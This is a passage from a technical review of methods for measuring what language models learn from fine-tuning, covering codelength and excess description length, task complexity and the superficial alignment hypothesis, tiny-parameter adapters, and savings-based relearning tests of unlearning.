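Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. On another part-of-speech dataset, layer 1 of the trained model had an accuracy of 97.8% and a codelength of 192 kilobits, against 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the untrained one. The untrained version's error rate was nearly double the trained model's (4.3% against 2.2%), so accuracy would have led to the same conclusion here, although a gap of 2.1 percentage points looks less impressive than the difference in codelength.

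In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues used codelength to study how much pre-training a model needs. They tested versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. For most tasks about grammar and meaning, nearly all of the reduction in codelength came within the first 100 million words. Scores on harder tests of language understanding kept rising well beyond a billion words, so a short code for grammatical labels does not mean a model has everything it needs to understand a text. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

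### When the ranking reverses

A codelength depends on how many labels Alice sends. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) objected in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the ranking of representations by codelength, or by accuracy at a fixed number of examples, can therefore reverse when the dataset grows.

They illustrate this with a puzzle. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label says whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. One learner is given a hint that usually matches the correct label, and the other is given the whole string. Suppose the hint is wrong 10% of the time and the string has 100 digits. At best, the learner with the hint needs 0.47 bits per label, however many labels there are. The learner with the string can work out the secret positions by solving equations. This takes about 100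 bits in total, after which it makes no more mistakes. The hint therefore gives the shorter code after 100 labels, at 47 bits against about 100, but the string gives the shorter code after 1,000 labels, at about 100 bits against 469.

The same reversal happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with training sets of different sizes. Layer 0's code was 12% shorter than layer 1's with 461 examples, but 76% longer with 474,838. They also compared three representations of handwritten digits, and the one with the lowest loss after 60 examples had the highest after about 32,000.

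The smaller sets were too small for any of the classifiers to do the task well, so there was little point in asking which was best. Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher first choose a loss, ε, that counts as solving the task, and then use one of two measures:

- **Surplus description length** is the number of bits spent above ε while learning. It equals the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at height ε, or Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε), where Lᵢ is the average loss after i examples.
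- **ε sample complexity** is the smallest number of examples that brings the average loss down to ε.

If ε is 0.2 bits in the earlier example, model A has a surplus of 100 × 0.8 = 80 bits. Model B has the same 80 bits plus 400 × 0.6 = 240, for a total of 320 bits. Model A needs 100 examples to reach the target, and model B needs 500. Another 1,000 labels at 0.2 bits each would add 200 bits to each model's codelength but would not change its surplus or the number of examples it needs.

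Both measures require a reachable target loss. If some labels are wrong or determined by chance, no amount of data will bring the loss to zero, and a target below the lowest possible loss would make both measures infinite. The original definition of surplus description length uses the lowest possible loss as the target, but researchers rarely know what it is. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the raw data and using its loss as the target. Donoway and colleagues instead use the final model's test loss and call the result excess description length.

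The measures also need enough data to reach the target. Without it, they give only a lower bound. Whitney and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers can see that it is too early to draw a conclusion. In the ELMo experiment, 461 examples were too few for any layer to reach the target. With the full dataset, layer 1 reached it after about 238,000 examples and layer 2 after about 475,000, while layer 0 never did. Surplus description length also needs a model that outputs probabilities, whereas sample complexity works with any score, such as 95% accuracy.

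With the new measures, the ranking still depends on a choice, now of a target loss instead of a dataset size. In the puzzle, the hint ranks higher if the target is 0.5 bits per label, and the string ranks higher if it is 0.1. But a target loss is easier to justify than a dataset size, because a researcher can say what level of performance counts as having the skill.

### The shortest program that does the task

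Codelength measures the information in the labels, but a researcher can also adapt a model with a prompt or a small set of new weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, introduced a measure that covers all of these methods. The task complexity, given a pre-trained model, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it has access to the model's weights:

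C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of any program P for which score(P with θ) ≥ δ

T is the task, δ is the chosen score and θ stands for the weights. If the program can be very short, the model must already contain most of the information the task needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds:

- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few solved examples, and in some cases an explanation of the task.
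- **Training examples.** The program contains compressed examples and fine-tunes the model on them. It works like the prequential code, because the model decompresses one batch, trains on it, and then decompresses the next with its updated weights. Here the program must include the questions as well as the answers.
- **Adapters.** The program contains low-rank corrections to the weights, which the researchers trained beforehand.

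They tested three open models on grade-school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and instructions with checkable rules, such as "use only lowercase". Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of plain text, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of that program may be ordinary computer code. The shortest programs generally used a prompt, and the script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program used one too, the prompt added only about 650 bits.

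Translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a measure of overlap with a human translation. Following instructions took much more information, and the models reached their best scores only with programs of just over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried all three kinds of program on models with random weights. Their best score on the mathematics problems with an untrained Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% with the pre-trained version. The short programs therefore depend on something the model learned in pre-training.

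The experiments can only give upper bounds on task complexity, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has tried. Finding a short program that works is therefore strong evidence that the model needed little extra information, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it needed a lot. The exact complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can find it for every task and score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't measure how much pre-training reduced the complexity, since that would require finding the shortest program that works without a model.

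The length also depends on what counts as part of the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count any of the standard Python libraries. They prove that using a different programming system changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task. That amount hardly matters for a program of several gigabytes, but it could matter a lot for one of 4,358 bits. Program length also does not measure effort, because a short program may need hours of computation and the count leaves out the data and search used to find it.

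### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed task complexity to clarify a dispute about post-training, which is all the training developers do after pre-training to make a model useful. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

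Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA* and tested it by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles and put together the other 250 by hand. People then compared the responses of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of leading models of the time on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's responses as equal to or better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that LIMA must have learned most of what it could do in pre-training, because 1,000 examples were too few to teach it.

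But people's preferences may depend more on style than on whether an answer is correct. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new mathematics problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging the responses to the same problems, preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. A preference test like the one in *LIMA* could therefore miss a large difference in ability.

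Raghavendra and colleagues also measured learning curves for several models on mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following, using up to 10,000 examples. Scores were still rising at the largest sizes, roughly in line with a power law. They sorted the wrong answers by type and found that 100 examples produced most of the improvement in format, while reasoning errors kept decreasing with more examples. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

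Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should not require scores to level off after a few examples. On some tasks, a model may need very little information to do fairly well but a great deal to do extremely well. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that a short program is enough to get a high score from a pre-trained model on many complex tasks. Olmo3-32B fits this version. It reached 72.2% with 4,358 bits but needed about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many, to reach 78.4%.

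The reply reconciles the two sets of results, but its claim is weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues said that pre-training supplies almost all of a model's abilities, whereas in the new version the rest of the curve can depend on new learning. The new version is also hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score must be. The rising scores don't settle the matter either, because, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have become better at reasoning or only better at applying the reasoning they already had.

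Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training shortened the programs needed to reach a model's best score and also raised that score. In mathematics, the pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas for the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The best score for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the pre-trained version on as many as 395,000 mathematics problems. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach, the best score should not have risen.

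Post-training may therefore have taught SmolLM3 something new, and its post-training data did include questions based on the training problems for this test. However, the developers also trained SmolLM3 on 3.2 trillion more tokens in an intermediate stage. In most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the version from before that stage as the pre-trained model. If they did so here too, some of the 24-point gain may have come from that additional pre-training.

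## Does the curve show an ability brought out or an ability taught?

When a model improves during fine-tuning, it may have learned something new. Or it may have had a latent ability, which it doesn't show by default but which a little training or a suitable prompt brings out. Researchers call training of the first kind teaching and the second kind elicitation. The difference matters for safety, because people with few examples and little computing power could bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has. Donoway and colleagues try to distinguish the two with excess description length (EDL):

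EDL = codelength − n × final test loss

The codelength is the number of bits needed to send the n training labels while the model is still learning, and the other term is the number that would be needed to send n new labels with the finished model. In the earlier example, 1,000 labels took 280 bits with model A and 520 with model B, and both models ended at 0.2 bits per label. Their EDLs are 280 − 200 = 80 bits and 520 − 200 = 320 bits. These equal the earlier surplus description lengths only because the final loss happens to equal the target.

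The codelength covers only the first pass through the data, but the final loss is measured after all the passes. If more passes lowered A's final loss to 0.1 bits, its EDL would rise to 180 bits, even though Alice would have sent Bob no additional bits.

Donoway and colleagues interpret EDL as the amount of generalizable information the model moved from the training labels into its weights. Other work supports this interpretation but doesn't quite prove it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses almost the same area under the loss curve to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the learned model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a similar quantity, prequential regret, is an upper bound on one kind of description length for the trained weights. But regret compares the learning model with a fixed model on the training labels, whereas EDL uses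 the loss on new examples.

### How EDL changes with more examples

To tell elicitation from teaching, Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. Here it is for models A and B, assuming a single pass through the data:

| Training examples | A, total bits | A, bits per example | B, total bits | B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.20 |
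| 400 | 80 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 80 | 0.16 | 320 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 | 320 | 0.32 |

After 100 examples, B has the lower EDL because it has learned so little. A's EDL per example falls after that, while B's jumps between 400 and 500 examples. This roughly matches what Donoway and colleagues predict: EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows when training elicits an ability, but may rise first when training teaches one. They explain both patterns with several simplified cases.

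Sometimes a model only has to choose between skills it already has. Suppose a model can compare ages but doesn't know whether the label "1" means older or younger. The first label takes 1 bit to encode and shows which meaning is right, so later labels take none. EDL is therefore 1 bit for any number of examples n, or 1/n bits per example.

Another case is a task with many separate components. Suppose there are 100 unrelated facts, with a two-way question about each, and every example tests one fact at random. A label costs 1 bit if its fact is new to the model and nothing if the model has seen it before. With K facts, a saving of Δ bits per known fact, and u = n/K, Donoway and colleagues derive:

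EDL per example = (Δ/u) × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)]

These are the values for both cases, in bits per example:

| Training examples | 10 | 50 | 100 | 180 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice to settle | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 100 facts to learn | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

After 10 examples, the model has learned roughly ten facts. These help with only a tenth of the test questions, so the final loss is still close to the starting loss and EDL is small. The value per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples, or 179 here. After that, most examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

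Donoway and colleagues describe this case as a phase transition, with EDL accelerating as the model gets close to seeing every fact. Seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average, but by their own formula total EDL grows fastest at 100 examples. Test accuracy doesn't rise suddenly late in training either. If the model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, its accuracy is about 55% after 10 examples, 82% after 100 and nearly 100% after 500.

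The score would jump late only if questions drew on several facts at once. If each question needed five facts, a model that had learned 63 of the 100 would have all five for only about 10% of the questions, while one that had learned 95 would have them for about 77%.

### An early jump from the answer format

Learning the answer format can produce a curve with two stages. Suppose the unfamiliar format at first adds 4 bits to the loss on each example, and this falls steadily to zero over 10 examples. The missing skill adds another 1 bit, which falls to zero over 1,000 examples. EDL per example is then about 2 bits at 10 examples, 0.2 at 200, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.13 at 4,000.

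A researcher who stopped at 200 examples would see only the fall from 2 bits to 0.2 and might mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues state that EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format, but their derivation gives a rise during that period and a fall just after it. They recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand, for instance with a few examples in the prompt.

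The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model might learn only the format. Random labels provide a check, because a model can't learn to predict new ones. If there are two equally likely labels and the model starts out giving each a probability of one half, the codelength is n bits and the final loss is 1 bit, so EDL is n − n × 1 = 0. If the model starts out giving probability to many other words, it can still learn which two labels are possible, and EDL will be above zero even though the labels are random. A model that memorises the random labels and becomes overconfident can have a final test loss above 1 bit, which makes EDL negative.

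### How much can one label tell a model?

Donoway and colleagues use the case of choosing between skills to explain why a single example can sometimes bring out an ability. They argue that a two-way label can provide many bits of information about the rule behind the task, even though the label's own entropy (its average length in the best code) is at most 1 bit.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules. Finding the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For a certain question, seven of the rules predict "younger" and one predicts "older". If the label is "older", only one rule remains. The model gave that label a probability of 1/8, so it takes 3 bits to encode. A label with two possible values can therefore supply more than 1 bit when it is surprising. But seven times out of eight the label will be "younger", which takes 0.19 bits to encode and eliminates one rule. On average,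 the label takes 0.54 bits to encode and removes 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the rule.

The paper goes further and claims that the average information a label gives about the rule, called the mutual information, can be much larger than the label's entropy. That is impossible, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either the label or the rule.

The paper states its claim about EDL more carefully in its formal proposition, where one example can add at most log₂ of the number of possible labels. This limit is correct on average, though a surprising label can exceed it. The paper also claims there that the example can remove more uncertainty about the rule than it adds to EDL, but the proposition's own conditions prevent this. Only one rule can fit the observed label, and every label must fit the same number of rules. There are therefore exactly as many rules as labels, so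 the two amounts are equal.

The explanation of elicitation doesn't depend on the mistaken claim. In the age example, the model needs one bit of information to learn what the labels mean, and it then saves a bit on every later question. A little information can therefore raise the score a lot if the model already has the skill. The "label" for a language model can also be a worked solution of several hundred words, which may contain far more than one bit.

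### Teaching the skill beforehand

*Bits That Count* tests these ideas on real models, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. In their preview, Donoway and colleagues list the models as Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. The last is named after a collection of simple children's stories and presumably could do little arithmetic before fine-tuning.

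The predicted shapes appeared across these models, for both arithmetic and reasoning. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily under elicitation but rose at first under teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, so the positive values reflect something learnable in the data. This check doesn't rule out shortcuts, because shuffling the labels destroys those too.

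These comparisons would be circular if the researchers classified a task as elicitation because its EDL was low. The most convincing experiment avoids this problem by changing what the model knows. The researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, using problems in operator notation (like 7 × 8), and then measured EDL on a task that depended on that skill. The task had looked like teaching before, but now it looked like elicitation, because EDL per example changed from rising to falling and the model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

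This is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, because the model and the final task were the same in both conditions. But the extra training could also have made the model more familiar with numbers, symbols or short answers. The best comparison would be with a copy trained for equally long on other problems in the same notation, such as addition. The experiment is also an unusually clear case, because a model that has just practised multiplication can readily use that skill, whereas it may have met other skills only in scattered passages during pre-training.

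### Bits per trainable parameter

Donoway and colleagues also report that the two kinds of learning need different numbers of parameters. They divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters and find the value above which a small adapter does worse than full fine-tuning. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and at least 1 bit per parameter for teaching. The rank-8 correction described earlier has 65,536 parameters, so its limit would be roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and at least 65,000 for teaching.

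The limit for teaching is plausibly a storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated a total capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. But the much lower limit for elicitation can't be a storage limit, since the same kind of adapter can hold at least ten times as much when it learns a new skill. Perhaps an adapter needs a certain number of parameters to influence the right parts of the network, however little information it has to store. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for both limits is an open question.

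### Training only a handful of parameters

Researchers can also limit the number of trainable parameters and measure how much of the improvement remains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the performance gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the share of the gap closed as the number of trained parameters increases.

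An update to 100 parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits, so most of what the improved model uses must come from the weights that did not change. Unlike EDL, this limit doesn't depend on how quickly the loss fell during training. The parameter counts are upper bounds, because training other parameters or using better settings might produce the same improvement with fewer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the update even smaller. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, multiplies a few trainable parameters by fixed random matrices and can share the same parameters across the whole network. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters (208 bits) and to 95% with 120.

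Part of that gain may come from how the model was prompted. In another experiment in the same paper, with different training data and prompts, the model scored 88.2% on the same problems before this training, and training 13 parameters raised the score to only 91.8%. Harder problems are better evidence. Across six mathematics tests, including this easy one, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 parameters, and to 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

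The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 parameters gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. They estimate that this method needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that training on a worked solution forces the model to learn many irrelevant details of how the solution is worded, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. The pre-trained model was the same in both cases, so a researcher who used only worked solutions could have concluded that it lacked an ability that rewards brought out.

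A small update can still take a lot of training data. In the experiment with school mathematics, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Training therefore used up to 90,000 rewards, each carrying at most 1 bit, to set 13 parameters. The number of parameters limits how much the update can store, but it does not show how few examples the model needs.

The results also vary between models. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) tested TinyLoRA on several model families. On Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest adapters kept much of the gain that larger ones produced, but on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B they changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on the two main tasks. Morris and colleagues likewise found that Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama, and suggested that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

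Even for Qwen, the gain was clearer when *How Low Can You Go* averaged the scores of four randomly sampled answers. When Qwen always chose its most likely next word, it started with a higher score and had less room to improve. This suggests that the tiny adapters raised Qwen's score partly by making it give its best answer more consistently.

A harder task may also need more trainable parameters, regardless of what the model already knows. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that a small image network needed more adjustable dimensions to learn 100 categories of photograph than to learn ten, although the network was nearly the same size. Parameter counts therefore need the same controls as learning curves, such as a model without pre-training. The count must also be small in absolute terms to be informative. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*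 (2026) reports that training a random 1% or less of a model's parameters can match reinforcement learning on all of them, but 1% of a billion parameters is 10 million.

### Reading EDL together with the score

A low EDL can mean several things. Here are four invented models that each train on 1,000 two-way labels:

| What happened in training | Loss per label | EDL | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
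| It brought out a latent ability | 1 bit for 10 labels, then 0.2 | 8 bits | Rises from chance to high |
| The model already showed the ability | 0.2 bits throughout | 0 bits | High throughout |
| The model learned nothing | 1 bit throughout | 0 bits | At chance throughout |
| It taught a new ability | 1 bit for 500 labels, then 0.2 | 400 bits | Rises from chance to high |

The first three models differ little in EDL but can be told apart by test score, so a low EDL is evidence of a latent ability only if the score also rises a lot. Because EDL subtracts the test loss n times, any error in that loss is multiplied by n. If the measured loss is off by 0.02 bits, EDL after 1,000 labels is off by 20 bits, more than twice the value for the latent ability in the table. Measuring a small EDL accurately therefore requires a large test set.

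The loss can also fall without the score improving much. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 examples of written-out reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion parameters got much better at reasoning. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved only slightly or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples fell. They may have learned to imitate the style of the reasoning without getting more answers right. That would still count as information gained under EDL, which uses only the loss.

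A low-rank adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters also produced large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the bigger model's advantage did not come just from having more weights to train. The paper suggests that general reasoning may be partly latent in larger models, though larger models might also be better at learning from 29 examples.

The wording of the training examples can also change the result. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) repeatedly rewrote parts of experts' solutions, favouring versions that were more probable under the model and still reached the right answer. Models learned chemistry better from the rewritten solutions than from the originals, and lost less of what they could do before. If the wording of the examples is improbable under a model, the model has to learn the wording as well as the task, which can make a latent ability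 look as if it needed teaching.

EDL also depends on the training settings. Suppose a low learning rate made model A need 500 labels instead of 100 to reach a loss of 0.2 bits. Its EDL would be 400 bits instead of 80, although the pre-trained model would be the same. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same training method for every model, but the same settings can suit one model better than another, as the comparison of Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed. Their theory covers only training on given answers, so it doesn't yet apply to the experiments with rewards.

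EDL can also be low when the model has learned something substantial, if few of the test questions need it. If a new skill lowers the loss by 1 bit on each question it applies to, but only 1% of the test questions need it, the average loss falls by just 0.01 bits. A probe dataset that tests a single skill makes this problem less likely.

EDL measures how much predictions improved, not how the model makes them. The simple rules that Liu and colleagues found for the questions about numbers take little information to learn, so EDL might be low and the score high even if the model had no latent ability to reason about numbers.

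### Two kinds of learning or one scale?

The words "elicitation" and "teaching" suggest two separate kinds of learning. The best evidence for this is that their limits per parameter differed by a factor of about 100 in the experiments. But researchers would find a large difference between clear cases of each even if most tasks fell somewhere in between.

A task can fall between elicitation and teaching, as the example with 100 facts shows. If the model already knows 50 of the facts, total EDL can reach only 50 bits instead of 100, and if it knows 90, only 10 bits. EDL per example still peaks at about 179 examples in both cases, because each missing fact is as rare in the training data as before. With 90 known facts, the low total would suggest elicitation, while the rise and fall in EDL per example would suggest teaching.

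The shape also depends on where the researcher starts measuring. If the task consisted of ten facts, all new to the model, EDL per example would peak before 20 examples. A researcher whose smallest training set had 32 examples would see EDL per example fall steadily and might call it elicitation, even though the model had learned new facts.

For a whole task, then, it makes more sense to ask how much the training taught than whether it taught anything. Boursier and Flammarion's network is another mixed case, because it had to learn one feature but already had the others. *Bits That Count* allows for such mixtures, since it says that EDL identifies the main way a model learns.

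The distinction between bringing out an ability and teaching one may not be sharp even for a single fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* finds that a model can have latent knowledge of a fact to different degrees, and treats learning the fact as a matter of speed rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

Researchers could test this by extending the multiplication experiment, teaching separate copies of the model a quarter, half or three quarters of the table beforehand instead of all of it. If the information needed for the later task fell gradually as copies were taught more of the table, that would favour treating bringing out and teaching an ability as points on a single scale. If it stayed high and then dropped suddenly once a copy had learned enough to work out the rest, the case for two distinct kinds would be stronger.

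## Do models learn faster what they already hold?

People can often relearn something they have forgotten in less time than it first took to learn. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), used this to measure memories that were too weak to recall. He timed himself memorising lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself memorising the same lists again. Psychologists call the share of time saved the savings:

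saving = (L − Lₜ) / L

Here L is the time it took to learn the list at first, and Lₜ is the time it took to relearn it after a delay t. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the saving is (20 − 12)/20 = 40%.

Excluding the time he spent reciting, Ebbinghaus needed 58% less time to relearn lists after about 20 minutes, 33.7% less after a day and about 20% less after a month. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment. A list took 30.8 repetitions to learn and 16.3 to relearn 20 minutes later, a saving of 47%. After 31 days the saving was only 4%.

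Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that if memory grows in proportion to learning time, a saving of 40% means that 40% of the memory is left. That condition seems roughly true of Ebbinghaus's data, but the learning curves of AI models are rarely straight lines, so a 40% saving may not mean the same for them. People also get better at memorising syllables in general, so someone might save time even on a list they had completely forgotten. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began measuring, to reduce this effect.

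A further problem with a pre-trained model is that nobody knows L, the time it took to learn a particular fact in pre-training, so researchers need a substitute. They can measure how long the model takes to learn facts it doesn't know, or how long a second model takes to learn the same material if it was never trained on it.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, compared how quickly a single model learned facts that it did and did not already know. The model was PaLM 2-S, from Google, and the facts were answers to questions like "Where is Paris located?". They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into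 four groups:

| Group | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Next, they fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model did best on questions outside the training set after 5 to 10 passes. By then it had learned most of the known facts in the set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all.

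This result supports the idea that models learn faster what they already hold. The model's general ability to learn can't explain the difference, since the known and unknown facts were in the same training run. But part of the difference comes from how Gekhman and colleagues sorted the questions. The model could already answer a highly known question when the prompt contained examples, so it had little left to learn except how to answer without them. The known facts may also have been easier, for instance because they concerned more famous people and places. The medical catalogue study described earlier helps here because it found that learning speed also depended on knowledge the model had only partly encoded.

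Gekhman and colleagues' curves show how many passes the model needed before it could answer its training questions, not how many examples it needed to answer new ones. Extra examples would hardly help with isolated facts. For instance, one unknown question asked where a place called Benedict is, and learning the locations of other towns would not reveal that it is in Hubbard County. Gekhman and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on different types of facts. These models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that the sorting had mislabelled few known facts as unknown.

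Learning the unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling other facts. When half the training questions were unknown, test accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period. Long training can therefore damage the knowledge a researcher is trying to measure, which is another reason to look at the early part of the curve.

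Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). The smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned nearly all its known training facts within one or two passes through the training data. It then answered 93% of the known questions held out of training, but that share fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts.

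Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation, that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Even a million invented facts caused almost no forgetting when they were about random identifiers instead of plausible names.

They also found that training only the attention layers, which pass information between the words of a text, separated known facts from unknown ones more sharply. The model learned 94.6% of the known training facts this way but only 1.0% of the unknown ones. When they trained all the weights, it learned 99.0% of the known facts and 94.6% of the unknown ones. So a fact that a model can learn with only its attention layers is probably one it already knew, at least in this setting. Kane and colleagues similarly limited the share of parameters that training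 could change.

### Relearning after unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. If the model then stops giving the right answers, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing sequences with the omitted rules. They could still interpret sequences that used them, however, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. In between, a test of the models' output would have suggested that the rules were gone.

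Relearning time applies the savings method to this problem. It is the number of training steps, or passes through the data, that a model needs to regain its original score on the removed material. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that some models quickly regain most of their accuracy but take very long to regain the rest, so researchers often stop counting when the model is slightly below its original score.

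Relearning time needs something to compare it with. *CovarNav* (2023), a paper on unlearning, uses a ratio called the Anamnesis Index:

index = relearning time of the unlearned model / learning time of a model trained from scratch without the removed material

If the unlearned model needs 30 steps and the other model needs 100, the index is 0.3. This equals a saving of 70%, where L is the other model's 100 steps. An index near 1 suggests that the unlearning worked. An index far above 1 may mean that the unlearning damaged the model and made it slow to learn.

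The comparison model should have been trained on everything except the removed material, because related knowledge also speeds up learning. A model with random weights would lack that related knowledge and learn more slowly, so comparing against it would exaggerate how much the unlearned model remembers.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison in *Lost but not erased*. They modelled their experiment on children adopted from abroad, who forget their first language but can later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, for instance from German to French. After 4,000 updates in French, the models predicted German words from speech with 25.9% accuracy, hardly better than the 25.4% they got when the speech was scrambled, so by this measure they had lost their German.

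Yet models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it learned it. Knowing any related language could explain some of this advantage, since models that had switched from English to French retained more information about German speech sounds than models trained only on French. But models that had lost a language relearned it faster than models that had started with a related one, so they must have kept something specific to the lost language. The advantage depended on the earliest layers of the network, which process basic features of sound.

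Many relearning tests have no such comparison. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the whole series, it knew nearly as much about them as the original model. This might show that the knowledge was still there, but 8,000 sentences can also teach a model a lot. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed a Llama 2 that had never been trained on the books.

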